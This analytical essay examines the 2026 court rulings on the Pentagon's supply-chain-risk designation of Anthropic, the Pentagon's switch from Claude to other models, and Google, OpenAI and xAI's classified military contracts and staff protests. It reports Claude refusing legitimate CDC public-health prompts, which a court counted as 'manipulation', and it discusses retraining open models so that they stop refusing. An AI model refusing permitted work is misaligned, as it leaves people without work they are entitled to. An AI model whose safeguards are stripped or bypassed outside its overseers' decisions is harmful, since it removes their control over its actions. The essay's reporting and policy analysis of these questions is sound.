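In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao held that the 2018 law covers a supplier that manipulates how its product works. Katsas, who wrote the majority opinion, counted Anthropic's training of Claude to decline some tasks as manipulation. He accepted that the company had "noble intentions", but wrote that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

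This reasoning avoids the weakness that hurt the government in California. The refusals are already inside the model, so it does not matter that Anthropic can't reach it once it is installed. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a critical account of the ruling by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the court also relied on Anthropic's theoretical ability to supply updates.

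The majority cited two incidents as evidence of the risk. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. A public-health agency has good reason to ask about dangerous germs, so refusals like these can be a serious nuisance. But the agency was using the commercial version of Claude, not Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

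The other incident concerned a military operation. Press reports that Anthropic put in the record identified it as the capture of Nicolás Maduro. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the evidence as showing that Anthropic had said an operation would violate its terms. The Northern District of California order gives a milder account, in which an unnamed Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in a conversation with a software supplier, and Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. The difference matters because a company that tried to stop a raid would be a much greater risk to the Pentagon than one whose employee asked about it afterwards.

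Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In her view, the 2018 law requires the same kind of malicious intent as the older one, so Hegseth had used it unlawfully. Trump appointed both judges in the majority, but another Republican president, George H. W. Bush, appointed Henderson.

The disagreement is over the words "otherwise manipulate". They follow "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and people usually read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering things like those before it. For example, "any cars, vans or other vehicles" probably does not include a child's tricycle. On this reading, manipulation has to be something like sabotage. Two other parts of the text support the majority. The list includes "extract data", which a company can do without malice, and Congress chose "any person" instead of "adversary". According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit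 Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the court noted that "manipulate" appears twice in the definition and does not always imply bad intent.

Henderson's reading leads to a better result. Every AI company shapes what its models will and won't do, so on the majority's reading they all manipulate their products. A Mondaq briefing for contractors warns that ordinary training and safety guardrails could now qualify as manipulation if they risk disrupting government work. When the court heard the case in May, Rao and Katsas raised concerns that apply to every large language model. Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" and Katsas worried that it might not work as the government wanted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

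Court review of the secretary's findings is lenient. Steptoe reports that the court required only a reasonable decision and resolved ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was involved. This weakens a possible defence of the ruling, that the secretary must still find the risk significant and exclusion necessary, and that a court will review those findings.

The court also excused the Pentagon's failure to give Anthropic the advance notice the law requires, calling the error harmless because a hearing would not have changed Hegseth's mind. Under that reasoning, officials have less reason to follow the procedure when they have already made up their minds. In California, Lin had rejected a similar argument because Hegseth might have decided differently with better information.

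### Can both rulings be right?

The two courts' readings of the statutes can be reconciled, because one law requires a hostile motive and, according to the D.C. Circuit, the other does not. Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the older law.

The rulings on speech are much harder to reconcile. Lin found that the government acted because Anthropic had publicly criticised it. The D.C. Circuit found no such connection and said the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) quotes an April order in which all three appeals judges, including Henderson, had already named Anthropic's refusal as the impetus.

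Part of the difference is that Lin also had to judge Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, which are harder to explain as contract management. A dispute about weapons explains why the government would refuse to buy Claude for weapons, but not why it would remove Claude from a housing agency.

The Pentagon won a narrower ban than Hegseth originally ordered. It covers Pentagon systems and contracts, not the rest of the government, and contractors may generally keep using Claude in unrelated business. Steptoe noted in October that the Pentagon had still not posted the formal exclusion order it needs to apply the ban broadly.

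Anthropic petitioned on October 13 for a rehearing by either the same three judges or the full D.C. Circuit. It argues that the majority turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticises the judges for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

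Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed Anthropic's request on November 18, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad significance. That claim is hard to accept because the ruling could affect any company that sells AI to the Pentagon. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the D.C. Circuit had reversed panel rulings favoring the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, however. The court had not announced a decision by late November.

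### Moving off Claude

The Pentagon started moving its classified work to other models without waiting for the courts. On September 10 Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent of it had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Palantir's work, including Maven, had moved months earlier. In March the chief information officer had allowed 180 days for the move, which ran out around September 1, so it was slightly late.

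Michael said soldiers who had tried newer versions of ChatGPT on Maven much preferred them to Claude and found Grok far faster than either. He had led the negotiations with Anthropic and written the case against it, so he is not a neutral judge of Claude. He also gave no figures for accuracy, which matters more than speed when a model helps choose targets. Still, if he is even roughly right, the military lost less by giving up Claude than its dependence on the model suggested.

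In the same remarks, Michael called the Pentagon's reliance on one model a mistake "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic". He would have been right to add suppliers even if Anthropic had accepted every term. The need for more suppliers explains why the Pentagon brought in OpenAI and xAI, whose contracts also involved arguments over limits. It doesn't explain why the Pentagon excluded Anthropic, since a military that can choose among three models is less dependent than one that can choose between two.

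If the Pentagon could replace Claude on Maven within months, it could perhaps have done so through ordinary purchasing decisions, without the designation. The designation may well have made Palantir and others move faster, however. The government argued that Anthropic often worked as a subcontractor, which the Pentagon can't dismiss directly. Lin replied that the ordinary rules already have ways to deal with risky subcontractors, and that nothing in the record explained why they would have been inadequate.

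### Did fear for national security drive the designation?

The timing counts against the Pentagon's account. The limits that supposedly made Anthropic dangerous were two years old. The new developments were the Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses" and the public argument that followed. Michael wrote his assessment one business day after Hegseth had ordered the result. This suggests that officials invoked security to carry out a decision they had already made.

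Several facts that Lin treated as contradictions are less damaging than they first appear. In the same meeting, Hegseth threatened to declare Claude essential and to declare its maker a danger, but a product can be essential while its supplier's terms make it unreliable. Michael's March 4 email also makes sense if the terms were the problem, since a new contract would have solved it.

These defences don't work if officials believed Anthropic might sabotage its own product. Forcing Anthropic to supply Claude would have given it more reason to do so, and no one would be "very close" to a contract with a company they suspected of sabotage. The government also told Lin's court that its concern about hidden changes existed regardless of its contractual rights. Lin took this as a concession that Anthropic could not have avoided the measures just by accepting the terms.

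The military's reported use of Claude in the Iran war fits the same pattern. Michael warned on March 2, the third day of the war, that Anthropic could disable Claude during combat. If that was likely, leaving the model in place would have been reckless. But officials might have judged that removing a working tool in wartime was even more dangerous, and a fixed, tested model is safer than a future version. The Pentagon audited its Anthropic software for malicious intrusions, and the government did not claim in court to have found any.

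After Lin's injunction, the administration reportedly let government employees and contractors keep using Claude. The National Review opinion piece *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* treats this as proof that no one seriously feared sabotage, but the administration may have obeyed the order while still believing the court was wrong.

Most plausibly, the Pentagon sincerely objected to a supplier setting limits, and it would probably have replaced Claude for that reason alone. The claim that Anthropic might sabotage its models has much less support, but it let Hegseth use a supply-chain designation, which could exclude a company quickly and without the procedure for an ordinary debarment. In the terms of securitisation theory, he sought an exception to the normal rules, and the courts were an audience that could refuse it. Judge Lin refused, while the D.C. Circuit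 accepted a version that did not depend on the sabotage claim.

### Mythos

The government treated Mythos, another Anthropic model, quite differently. Mythos is strong at cybersecurity work, including finding software flaws that attackers could exploit. Anthropic announced the model on April 7 but did not put it on general sale. Instead, it began Project Glasswing to deploy Mythos for defensive cybersecurity, and it briefed senior officials before anyone outside the company could use the model.

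Security concerns seem to have changed this decision, since a company that wants revenue would normally sell its best model widely. The restrictions also matched the stated reason, because defenders need time to repair flaws before attackers use the same model to find them. Anthropic may have had other motives. A restricted release attracts publicity, and free help for national-security agencies was useful to a company the Pentagon had just called a threat. But the danger explains the focus on defence better than those benefits do.

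Officials were interested in Mythos even though the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic under the 2018 law was still in force. On April 17, Amodei discussed working together on the model with senior White House staff. Around the same time, NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began to deploy it, according to news reports cited by the federal court for the Northern District of California.

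The government submitted no evidence to explain why it would work with a company it considered an intolerable risk. One possible explanation is that the danger depends on the task. If Mythos refuses to examine software, an analyst can try another tool, whereas a refusal during a battle could get people killed. But if that was the Pentagon's reason, it could have excluded Claude from combat systems and kept using it elsewhere.

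## Google, OpenAI and xAI: from bans on military use to classified contracts

Google and OpenAI once published rules against some of the military work they now do. Google pledged in 2018 not to build AI for weapons and dropped the pledge in February 2025. OpenAI banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024. By the end of April 2026, both companies and xAI had agreed to let the Pentagon use their models on classified networks for any lawful purpose, a term that Anthropic refused.

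### Google's pledge

Around the start of June 2018, Google said it would not renew its contract for Project Maven, which its staff had protested. It published its AI principles about a week later, on June 7, according to AFP's *Google won't use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2018). The principles therefore did not cause the withdrawal, and they fell well short of a ban on military work.

Google promised not to design or deploy weapons, or anything else whose "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". It also ruled out surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". But it said it would keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. In December 2022, while the pledge was still in force, Google won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract, according to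 The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*.

In February 2025 Google dropped its list of things it would not do and adopted three general tenets that do not mention weapons. Google's announcement, *Responsible AI*, cites "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and argues that democracies should lead. Google still promises to stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and to assess whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its risks. These promises are much looser than the old list, because international law permits most weapons and Google itself judges whether the benefits outweigh the risks.

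The old pledge might not have ruled out the classified deal of 2026, because the principal purpose of a general-purpose model is not to injure anyone. However, the pledge's term "implementation" could cover a model that a command uses mainly to choose targets. Google would have had to find out what the Pentagon was doing with the model to apply that test.

Google was still reluctant to do some military work after it dropped the pledge. On February 11, 2026, it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice control for swarms of autonomous drones, although it had advanced in the competition. Google officially cited a lack of resources, but records seen by Bloomberg and cited by The Next Web show that the withdrawal followed an internal ethics review. Both versions of Google's principles treated custom work differently from the sale of a general-purpose tool. Engineers who improve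 Gemini, unlike those who build voice control for a drone swarm, do not know whether an officer will use their work to write a memo or plan a strike.

### OpenAI's ban and xAI's lack of one

Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned activity with a high risk of physical harm and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported that the new version removed the words "military and warfare" but kept a ban on developing or using weapons and told users not to harm themselves or others.

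OpenAI first described the change as part of a rewrite for clarity. It then added that it was working with DARPA on cybersecurity tools, and that it "was not clear" whether the old policy allowed such work, according to Verdict. The complaint is fair, since the old wording, read literally, would have stopped a military hospital from using ChatGPT to draft appointment letters. But OpenAI could have made exceptions for hospitals and cybersecurity instead of removing the whole category. Heidy Khlaaf, an AI safety specialist who had written a paper with OpenAI researchers, told The Intercept that OpenAI had replaced a clear prohibition with flexibility and compliance with the law.

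OpenAI's ban on military use may have had little effect while it lasted. In 2023 the company declined to say whether it would enforce the ban, and The Intercept found signs that US military staff were already using custom versions of ChatGPT for paperwork.

OpenAI's public rules are still stricter than its dealings with the Pentagon suggest. An October 2025 copy of OpenAI's *Usage Policies* prohibits "weapons development, procurement, or use" and bars national security or intelligence purposes "without our review and approval". Under the second rule, OpenAI can approve such uses, and the details of what it permits are in contracts that are mostly not public.

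xAI had no military ban to drop. xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* of January 2025 prohibited "critically" harming human life and developing weapons of mass destruction, and the company kept both rules when it later reissued the policy under the name SpaceXSI. In July 2025 xAI launched Grok for Government, which promised models for classified settings. It did so days after apologising for antisemitic output from Grok, as Engadget's *xAI starts offering Grok to US government agencies* noted.

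A company's earlier rules were a poor predictor of what it would accept in 2026. Google and OpenAI had dropped their bans on military use and xAI never had one, yet all three agreed to the same basic term. Anthropic refused it, although it had put its model on classified networks before any of them.

### What the 2025 contracts bought

The Pentagon's July 2025 agreements with Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic were worth up to $200 million each. By about March 2026, it had committed only $2 million under OpenAI's agreement, according to procurement records cited in Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*. OpenAI earned more from a separate $3.5 million contract to train staff at Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare headquarters.

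Biddle obtained more than 400 pages of the contract documents, many of them heavily redacted. The companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The work ranged from logistics to intelligence and "warfighting".

All four companies also agreed to exchange information with the Pentagon. Officials could brief them on military operations, threats and plans for adopting AI. In return, the companies would comment on the Pentagon's AI strategies, forecast the risks of future models, and take part in crisis simulations. Google would also brief officials on how America's adversaries use AI.

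This arrangement lets suppliers help write the strategy that determines how much the Pentagon buys from them. Khlaaf, now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Biddle that the laboratories' risk forecasts tend to stress dangers that serve their interests, including "a purported AI arms race". The Pentagon still has good reason to consult them, since few outsiders know what the next models will do. It would get more reliable advice if it also paid someone without a commercial interest to check the forecasts.

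Each contract lists "autonomous systems" among the areas where the companies would refine their models. Anthropic and OpenAI say they keep their models out of fully autonomous weapons, and Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher, takes the listing as evidence that the laboratories' red lines are illusory. The phrase alone does not prove this, because an autonomous system may be a minesweeper or a supply truck, and the descriptions of later additions to the contracts are redacted.

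One disputed document concerns the "minimal refusal rates" that the Pentagon wanted from OpenAI. OpenAI says it rejected the phrase and that the document was an early draft. Biddle had asked the government only for final contracts, and nothing he received was marked as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation within hours, after Biddle had contacted OpenAI. A separate paper, signed on February 6, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to some version of the amendment. Both sides agree that the Pentagon asked for fewer refusals, but it is unclear from the public record whether OpenAI ever accepted.

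### The classified agreements

xAI had accepted "all lawful use" on classified networks by February 23, 2026, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). OpenAI reached its agreement on February 27. Google signed at 4 p.m. on April 27, by amending its existing contract, as Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) reported.

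On May 1 the Pentagon announced classified agreements with seven firms: Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX (which now owns xAI) and the startup Reflection. Oracle joined as an eighth. The Pentagon said it would put the tools to "lawful operational use", according to The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"*.

The change was more gradual than the announcement made it look. OpenAI said its deal was the one it had already announced, and Amazon and Microsoft had worked on classified systems for years, as Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026) reports. Nvidia and Reflection were new to such work, and Reflection had not yet released a model, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*.

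These two newcomers may matter most for limits on military use, because they make open models, which a customer can inspect and modify. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that this openness improves security. It would also let the Pentagon retrain a model, without asking the supplier, so that it stops refusing requests. The arguments about what OpenAI and Google may forbid would then matter much less.

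### What the limits require

OpenAI and Google both say that the military will not use their models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. The public contract wording is less definite. OpenAI published the main clauses of its contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), while the wording of Google's agreement is known from press reports. In September, The Intercept was still waiting for the government to release xAI's and Google's classified contracts.

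| | OpenAI | Google |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permitted use | "all lawful purposes" | "any lawful government purpose" |
| Domestic surveillance | "shall not be intentionally used" for it | "should not be used for" mass surveillance |
| Autonomous weapons | No independent direction of them where law or policy requires human control | "should not be used for" them without appropriate human oversight |
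| Safety filters | OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" | Google must help change them on request |
| Stopping a use | OpenAI may end the contract after a violation | No right to veto lawful operational decisions |

OpenAI's clause on weapons depends on the Pentagon's own rules. The military may not let the model "independently direct autonomous weapons" in cases where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which is not clearly the same as human control. The clause does not forbid anything in cases where no rule requires human control.

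OpenAI says the contract refers to the law and policy of early 2026, so that later changes cannot loosen its limits. The published text only partly supports this. It cites the directive by its date, January 25, 2023, in a sentence about testing, but the sentence about human control has no date. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) points to the phrase "consistent with applicable law", which would ordinarily mean the law in force when someone uses the system.

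OpenAI also treats supplying its model only through the cloud as a safeguard, arguing that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on board. That is true of a drone that has lost its radio link, and a Google researcher told Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, that current models are too big and slow to run on a drone. But a model in a data centre could still pick a target and send the coordinates to a drone, and only the contract and OpenAI's filters restrict that use.

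The limit on surveillance is stronger. Legal experts cited by Nolan say US law lets agencies buy personal data from brokers and have AI analyse it. OpenAI's first text barred only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. On March 2, after heavy criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a ban on "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, which also covers data bought from brokers. The ban appears to go further than the law, so it is a real concession, but an agency could claim that it collected Americans' data by accident while looking for foreigners.

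Emil Michael wrote his memorandum on the danger posed by Anthropic the same day. The Pentagon had accepted a limit from OpenAI that was very close to one of the two Anthropic had insisted on. The Pentagon might answer that OpenAI had already agreed to "all lawful purposes" and that the addition only restated the law. If so, the addition gives Americans little protection from surveillance that the law allows.

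Google's wording is weaker because "should not" is advice, and experts told Nolan that it puts no enforceable duty on the Pentagon. The wording is also ambiguous. The phrase "without appropriate human oversight and control" comes at the end of the sentence and may apply to surveillance as well as weapons. If so, the military could use Gemini for mass surveillance as long as someone supervised it.

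None of the public wording specifies who would settle a dispute over what is lawful. In practice, Pentagon lawyers would decide before an operation, and a company could object only if it learned of the operation.

OpenAI has the better chance of finding out. It says it runs and updates classifiers, which are programs that flag forbidden requests, and has engineers and safety researchers with security clearances. If these controls work as described, they improve on Anthropic's earlier arrangement, which relied on the contract alone. But under the February 27 amendment that Biddle obtained, OpenAI's engineers will help staff use the system and may work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands. They may notice misuse, but they are not auditors. The government redacted the amendment's "System Oversight" section in full.

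Google cannot see what users ask Gemini on these networks or what they do with the answers, according to The Next Web. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg he did not know whether the military had used the company's tools in the strike on the school in Minab. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, says the Pentagon may also lack information, because suppliers' trade secrets can keep it from getting the data it needs to monitor a system's performance.

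To stop a use, OpenAI would have to end the contract, which it can do if the Pentagon breaches its terms. It would first have to detect a violation and reject the Pentagon's reading of the law, and it would risk the treatment Anthropic received. Google gave up more, since its agreement denies it any right to "veto lawful government operational decision-making", according to Tom's Hardware. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Nolan that Google has to remove any safeguard that blocks something lawful the government wants to do. He also cautioned that OpenAI has published only part of its contract, and that other parts may undo its assurances.

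One could defend Google's terms, like Hegseth's clause, by arguing that elected governments should set the limits. OpenAI also writes that democratic institutions should decide how governments use AI. But those institutions have decided very little so far. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reported that Congress was far from passing limits in April. One advocacy group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, was asking Congress to require that a person have at least five seconds to consider an AI weapon's action. Until the law contains at least a rule like that, a promise to obey the law leaves the Pentagon wide discretion.

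### Why the companies changed course

Google attributed its reversal to international competition, perhaps sincerely. But in July 2017, almost a year before Google made its pledge, China had already published its plan to lead the world in AI. The existence of a rival therefore cannot explain the change, though growing fear of that rival could. The case is clearer for OpenAI, which spoke of clarity and cybersecurity when it dropped its ban in January 2024. It cited "growing threats from potential adversaries" in February 2026, when it had to defend a classified contract. Its leaders may have worried about China all along, but the company made that argument publicly two years after changing its policy.

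The hope of later revenue is a more plausible explanation than immediate revenue. Even the full $200 million would be less than a tenth of 1 per cent of the $240 billion backlog of orders that Google's chief executive announced at its 2026 cloud conference. Fortune (2024) described most of the military's work with generative AI as small projects and tests, but the eventual relationship with Silicon Valley as potentially huge. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to tolerate military customers by January 2024, because its largest backer, Microsoft, was a major defence contractor that resold OpenAI's software.

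The products had also changed. In 2018 Google was adapting AI to analyse drone footage for one military project. By 2024 a single chatbot could serve a school, a bank and an air force, and barring the air force would have excluded its accountants as well as its targeting staff. That made a blanket ban awkward, but it doesn't explain why Google removed a pledge that covered only weapons and abusive surveillance.

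OpenAI changed its policy a year before Trump returned to office, so pressure from his administration cannot explain that change. Such pressure could explain why Google dropped its pledge within weeks of his inauguration, but the timing is the only public evidence for this. The administration had a much clearer effect on the contracts. xAI, OpenAI and Google all accepted some version of "any lawful use" within four months of Hegseth's January order.

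Fear of exclusion cannot explain all three agreements either. xAI had accepted by February 23, four days before Trump and Hegseth announced their measures against Anthropic. It may have known of the threats, but the dispute over terms also gave it a chance that the quality of its model might not have. Engadget's *The US military will reportedly use Elon Musk's Grok AI* reports that officials considered Grok less advanced and reliable than Claude.

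OpenAI is harder to judge because it reached its agreement on the day Anthropic's deadline expired. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the deal "definitely rushed". OpenAI says it wanted to calm the conflict between the Pentagon and the laboratories, and that it told the government not to designate Anthropic. It also stood to take over Anthropic's work. OpenAI and the Pentagon were amending their contract three weeks before the deal, which suggests the relationship was growing before the ultimatum. But that amendment may have concerned the GenAI.mil portal, since the Pentagon announced three days later that ChatGPT would be added to it.

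Google signed two months after the measures against Anthropic, so fear could have influenced its decision. Nolan reports that Google can now argue that refusing such terms carries serious legal and business risks. Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind scientist, wrote when the deal became public that he had spent two months trying to prevent it, which suggests that Google was considering it by about the end of February. But Google was already moving towards military work, having dropped its pledge a year earlier and supplied the first model for GenAI.mil in December 2025. Anthropic's exclusion may still have affected the terms that Google accepted. By April, Hegseth's order, Anthropic's exclusion and the rivals' deals all gave Google reasons to sign, and the timing doesn't show how much each one mattered.

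The order of events shows how the companies lost bargaining power. By the time Google signed, the Pentagon had agreements with OpenAI and xAI and no longer depended on Claude alone, so a refusal from Google would have done it little harm. OpenAI had asked the Pentagon to offer every laboratory the same terms it gave OpenAI. Google accepted what appear to be weaker terms, either because the Pentagon no longer needed to offer more or because Google did not ask for more.

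## Executives in uniform, staff protests and the argument about militarised culture

On June 13, 2025, the US Army swore in four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in its Reserve. They were Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer; Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer; Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer; and Bob McGrew, an adviser to the AI company Thinking Machines Lab who had previously led research at OpenAI. They formed a new unit, Detachment 201, whose members advise the Army part-time and keep their civilian careers, according to the Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025).

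Ten months later, more than 600 Google employees asked their chief executive to refuse classified military work, and Google signed the contract the same day. People cite both events to argue that military aims are becoming normal in civilian companies. That argument combines several claims, some with much better evidence than others.

### What Detachment 201 does

None of the four men had a military background, and the Army gave them two weeks of training, some of it online. Military.com's *Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves* (2025) put the pay at roughly $10,000 a year. Sankar, who had sold $367.9 million of Palantir stock the year before, pledged to give away his Army pay. The access that comes with the job is more valuable than the pay, since lieutenant colonel is often the lowest rank admitted to meetings at the Pentagon.

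Nearly two dozen officials, congressional aides and analysts who spoke to Military.com strongly supported bringing technologists into uniform, but that access worried many of them. The executives would not recuse themselves from business dealings with the Pentagon, and OpenAI announced a $200 million defence contract within days of the ceremony.

A year later the Army described much stricter rules. A spokesman said officers in the unit must recuse themselves from any matter that affects their financial interests, according to DefenseScoop's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (2026). They file confidential financial disclosures, lawyers review each task they receive, and the law bars them from choosing vendors.

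These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the Army's rules govern what Sankar does as an officer. As the spokesman described them, the rules would not stop him from selling Palantir's software to the Army in his civilian job.

The conflict-of-interest rules also work better for purchasing decisions than for strategic advice. The Army says the first four officers influenced its "foundational strategies for autonomous systems". A strategy that favours robot boats helps every company that makes them, even if no officer in the unit picks a supplier. Lawyers may catch such conflicts, but outsiders cannot check because the disclosures are confidential.

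Strict rules also limit how the Army can use Sankar's expertise. He is one of the most experienced people in military software, but Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, said Sankar may not deal with AI programmes in his reserve role. Miller said he had been very helpful on managing talent.

The executives could have given advice as civilians, but Miller said they wanted to serve in uniform, and that units respond differently to someone "wearing the cloth of our nation". He is probably right, since a soldier may tell a fellow officer about a fault that she would not mention to a salesman. But the uniform can also affect people at the company. An engineer at Meta who objects to a defence contract may have to raise it with an executive who is an Army officer. No public evidence shows that this has kept anyone there quiet.

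### Protest at Google and OpenAI

Google's staff once had considerable power over military work. In 2018 more than 3,000 of them signed a petition against Project Maven and about a dozen resigned (Fortune, 2018), and Google let the contract end. In May 2024 nearly 200 Google DeepMind employees, about 5 per cent of the laboratory's staff, asked Google to drop its military customers. Google took no decisive action, according to TechRadar's *Google DeepMind workers protest over US military and defense contracts*. That year Google also fired American employees for protesting against Project Nimbus, its cloud contract with the Israeli government, according to *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza* (HR NEWS, 2026).

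*Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) is the most detailed account of the 2026 campaign. Alex Turner, the DeepMind scientist who tried to stop the classified deal, expected Google to disregard the resignation of 100 engineers, but not of a few people it could hardly replace. He therefore focused on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had signed a pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. About 250 colleagues signed a petition asking Dean to oppose the deal. Dean publicly backed Anthropic in a court brief, but Turner does not believe Dean used his full influence inside Google.

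Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for a body to review military contracts. Google's cloud business would have held two of the body's seven seats, and the body could have delayed a deal by at most 10 days. Management could have overruled it, but the AI staff would have been told of this in a yearly report. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, asked Turner to have two senior policy staff evaluate the plan. Turner says he never received an assessment, though he acknowledges that there may have been a legitimate reason.

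The letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, followed on April 27. The signatories included more than 20 directors and vice presidents, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. They wrote that AI systems "can centralize power and that they do make mistakes", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). Their main argument was that Google cannot see what happens on a classified network, so it can only be sure of avoiding harmful uses by refusing all classified work.

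A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the number of signatures later reached about 1,000. But Google is not known to have changed the contract. A memo to employees said that the company "proudly" works with the military.

Staff at DeepMind in Britain turned to trade unions to seek an independent ethics body, a promise not to build technology meant mainly to cause harm, and the right to refuse projects on moral grounds. Engadget's *Google’s Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize* says they voted to unionise in April. Google said there had been no such vote, according to Outlook Business' *DeepMind Workers Revolt Against Google’s Pentagon Partnership* (2026). Perhaps only existing union members voted, to seek recognition.

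OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon led to dissent among employees, a customer boycott of ChatGPT and at least one senior resignation. Sam Altman apologised for the "sloppy and opportunistic" agreement, Nolan reports, and OpenAI added its limits on domestic surveillance within days. It is impossible to tell how much of this was due to staff, because customers were also protesting and the Pentagon had just banned Claude and needed a replacement.

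Google's staff had less bargaining power. Laura Nolan, who left the company over Maven, told Fortune's Beatrice Nolan that layoffs had weakened engineers' position and that managers hoped AI might replace some of them. Laura Nolan also said that Google had made organising harder by shutting many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after 2018.

The old protest had still made Google a less attractive supplier. Turner quotes a New York Times report from March 2026 that some Pentagon officials hesitated to rely on Google because it had walked away from Maven. But by then the Pentagon had other suppliers.

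### Do dissenters leave or fall silent?

Some staff do leave, including Turner and René Mayrhofer, who worked on Android security. Mayrhofer is a pacifist and wrote that he would not work for militaries engaged in offensive war, according to eWeek's *Google Security Leader Resigns, Says Company Has ‘Lost Its Moral Compass’*. In October Sofia Liguori resigned from DeepMind, where she had worked on routing electricity through power grids. Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that she objected to Google's contracts with the American and Israeli militaries and said its technology "automatically makes it easier to escalate the brutality of war". Dean had also left by August, but nothing public connects his departure to the deal.

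A handful of resignations does not establish a trend at a company as large as Google. A comparison of departure rates between people who signed the letter and similar colleagues who did not would be better evidence.

If employees who object to military work left, the culture could change without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 20 people in a department of 100 object. If ten of them leave and their replacements don't object, the number of objectors halves. Recruitment could have the same effect. Mayrhofer thinks Google's earlier commitments attracted engineers who cared about human rights, so fewer of them might join without those commitments.

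The evidence that dissenters fall silent is weaker. Hundreds signed the letter. On his last day, Turner used a DeepMind discussion channel to dispute Hassabis's claim that Google's principles had not changed, and many colleagues there said they were disappointed.

The letter attracted far fewer signatures than the 2018 petition. Staff could have been afraid to sign, or they could have been unaware of the issue, since the researcher who spoke to Nolan said many had not heard of the deal and some had not heard of the letter. More of Google's staff may also now approve of military work. An anonymous survey would help to separate these explanations.

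People outside the companies stayed quiet too. Turner says that after a nearly unanimous show of hands at its conference, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI promised its members a poll on supporting Anthropic but never held it. The association is a nonprofit, so work on military contracts cannot explain its silence. Turner suspects that fear of the Trump administration was part of the reason.

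### Language and careers

The claim that military language has become ordinary inside AI companies is mostly unsupported. The U.S. Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* (2026) quotes Dane Knecht of Cloudflare, who joined Detachment 201 in June 2026, as saying he wanted to help the Army "maintain a strategic advantage". But people talk like that in Army press releases, so the quote is weak evidence of how they talk in meetings at Cloudflare.

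Researchers could compare job advertisements and internal presentations over several years. They would have to read military terms in context, because opponents use them too. Protesters outside DeepMind's London office in February carried a banner that read "No AI in the kill chain".

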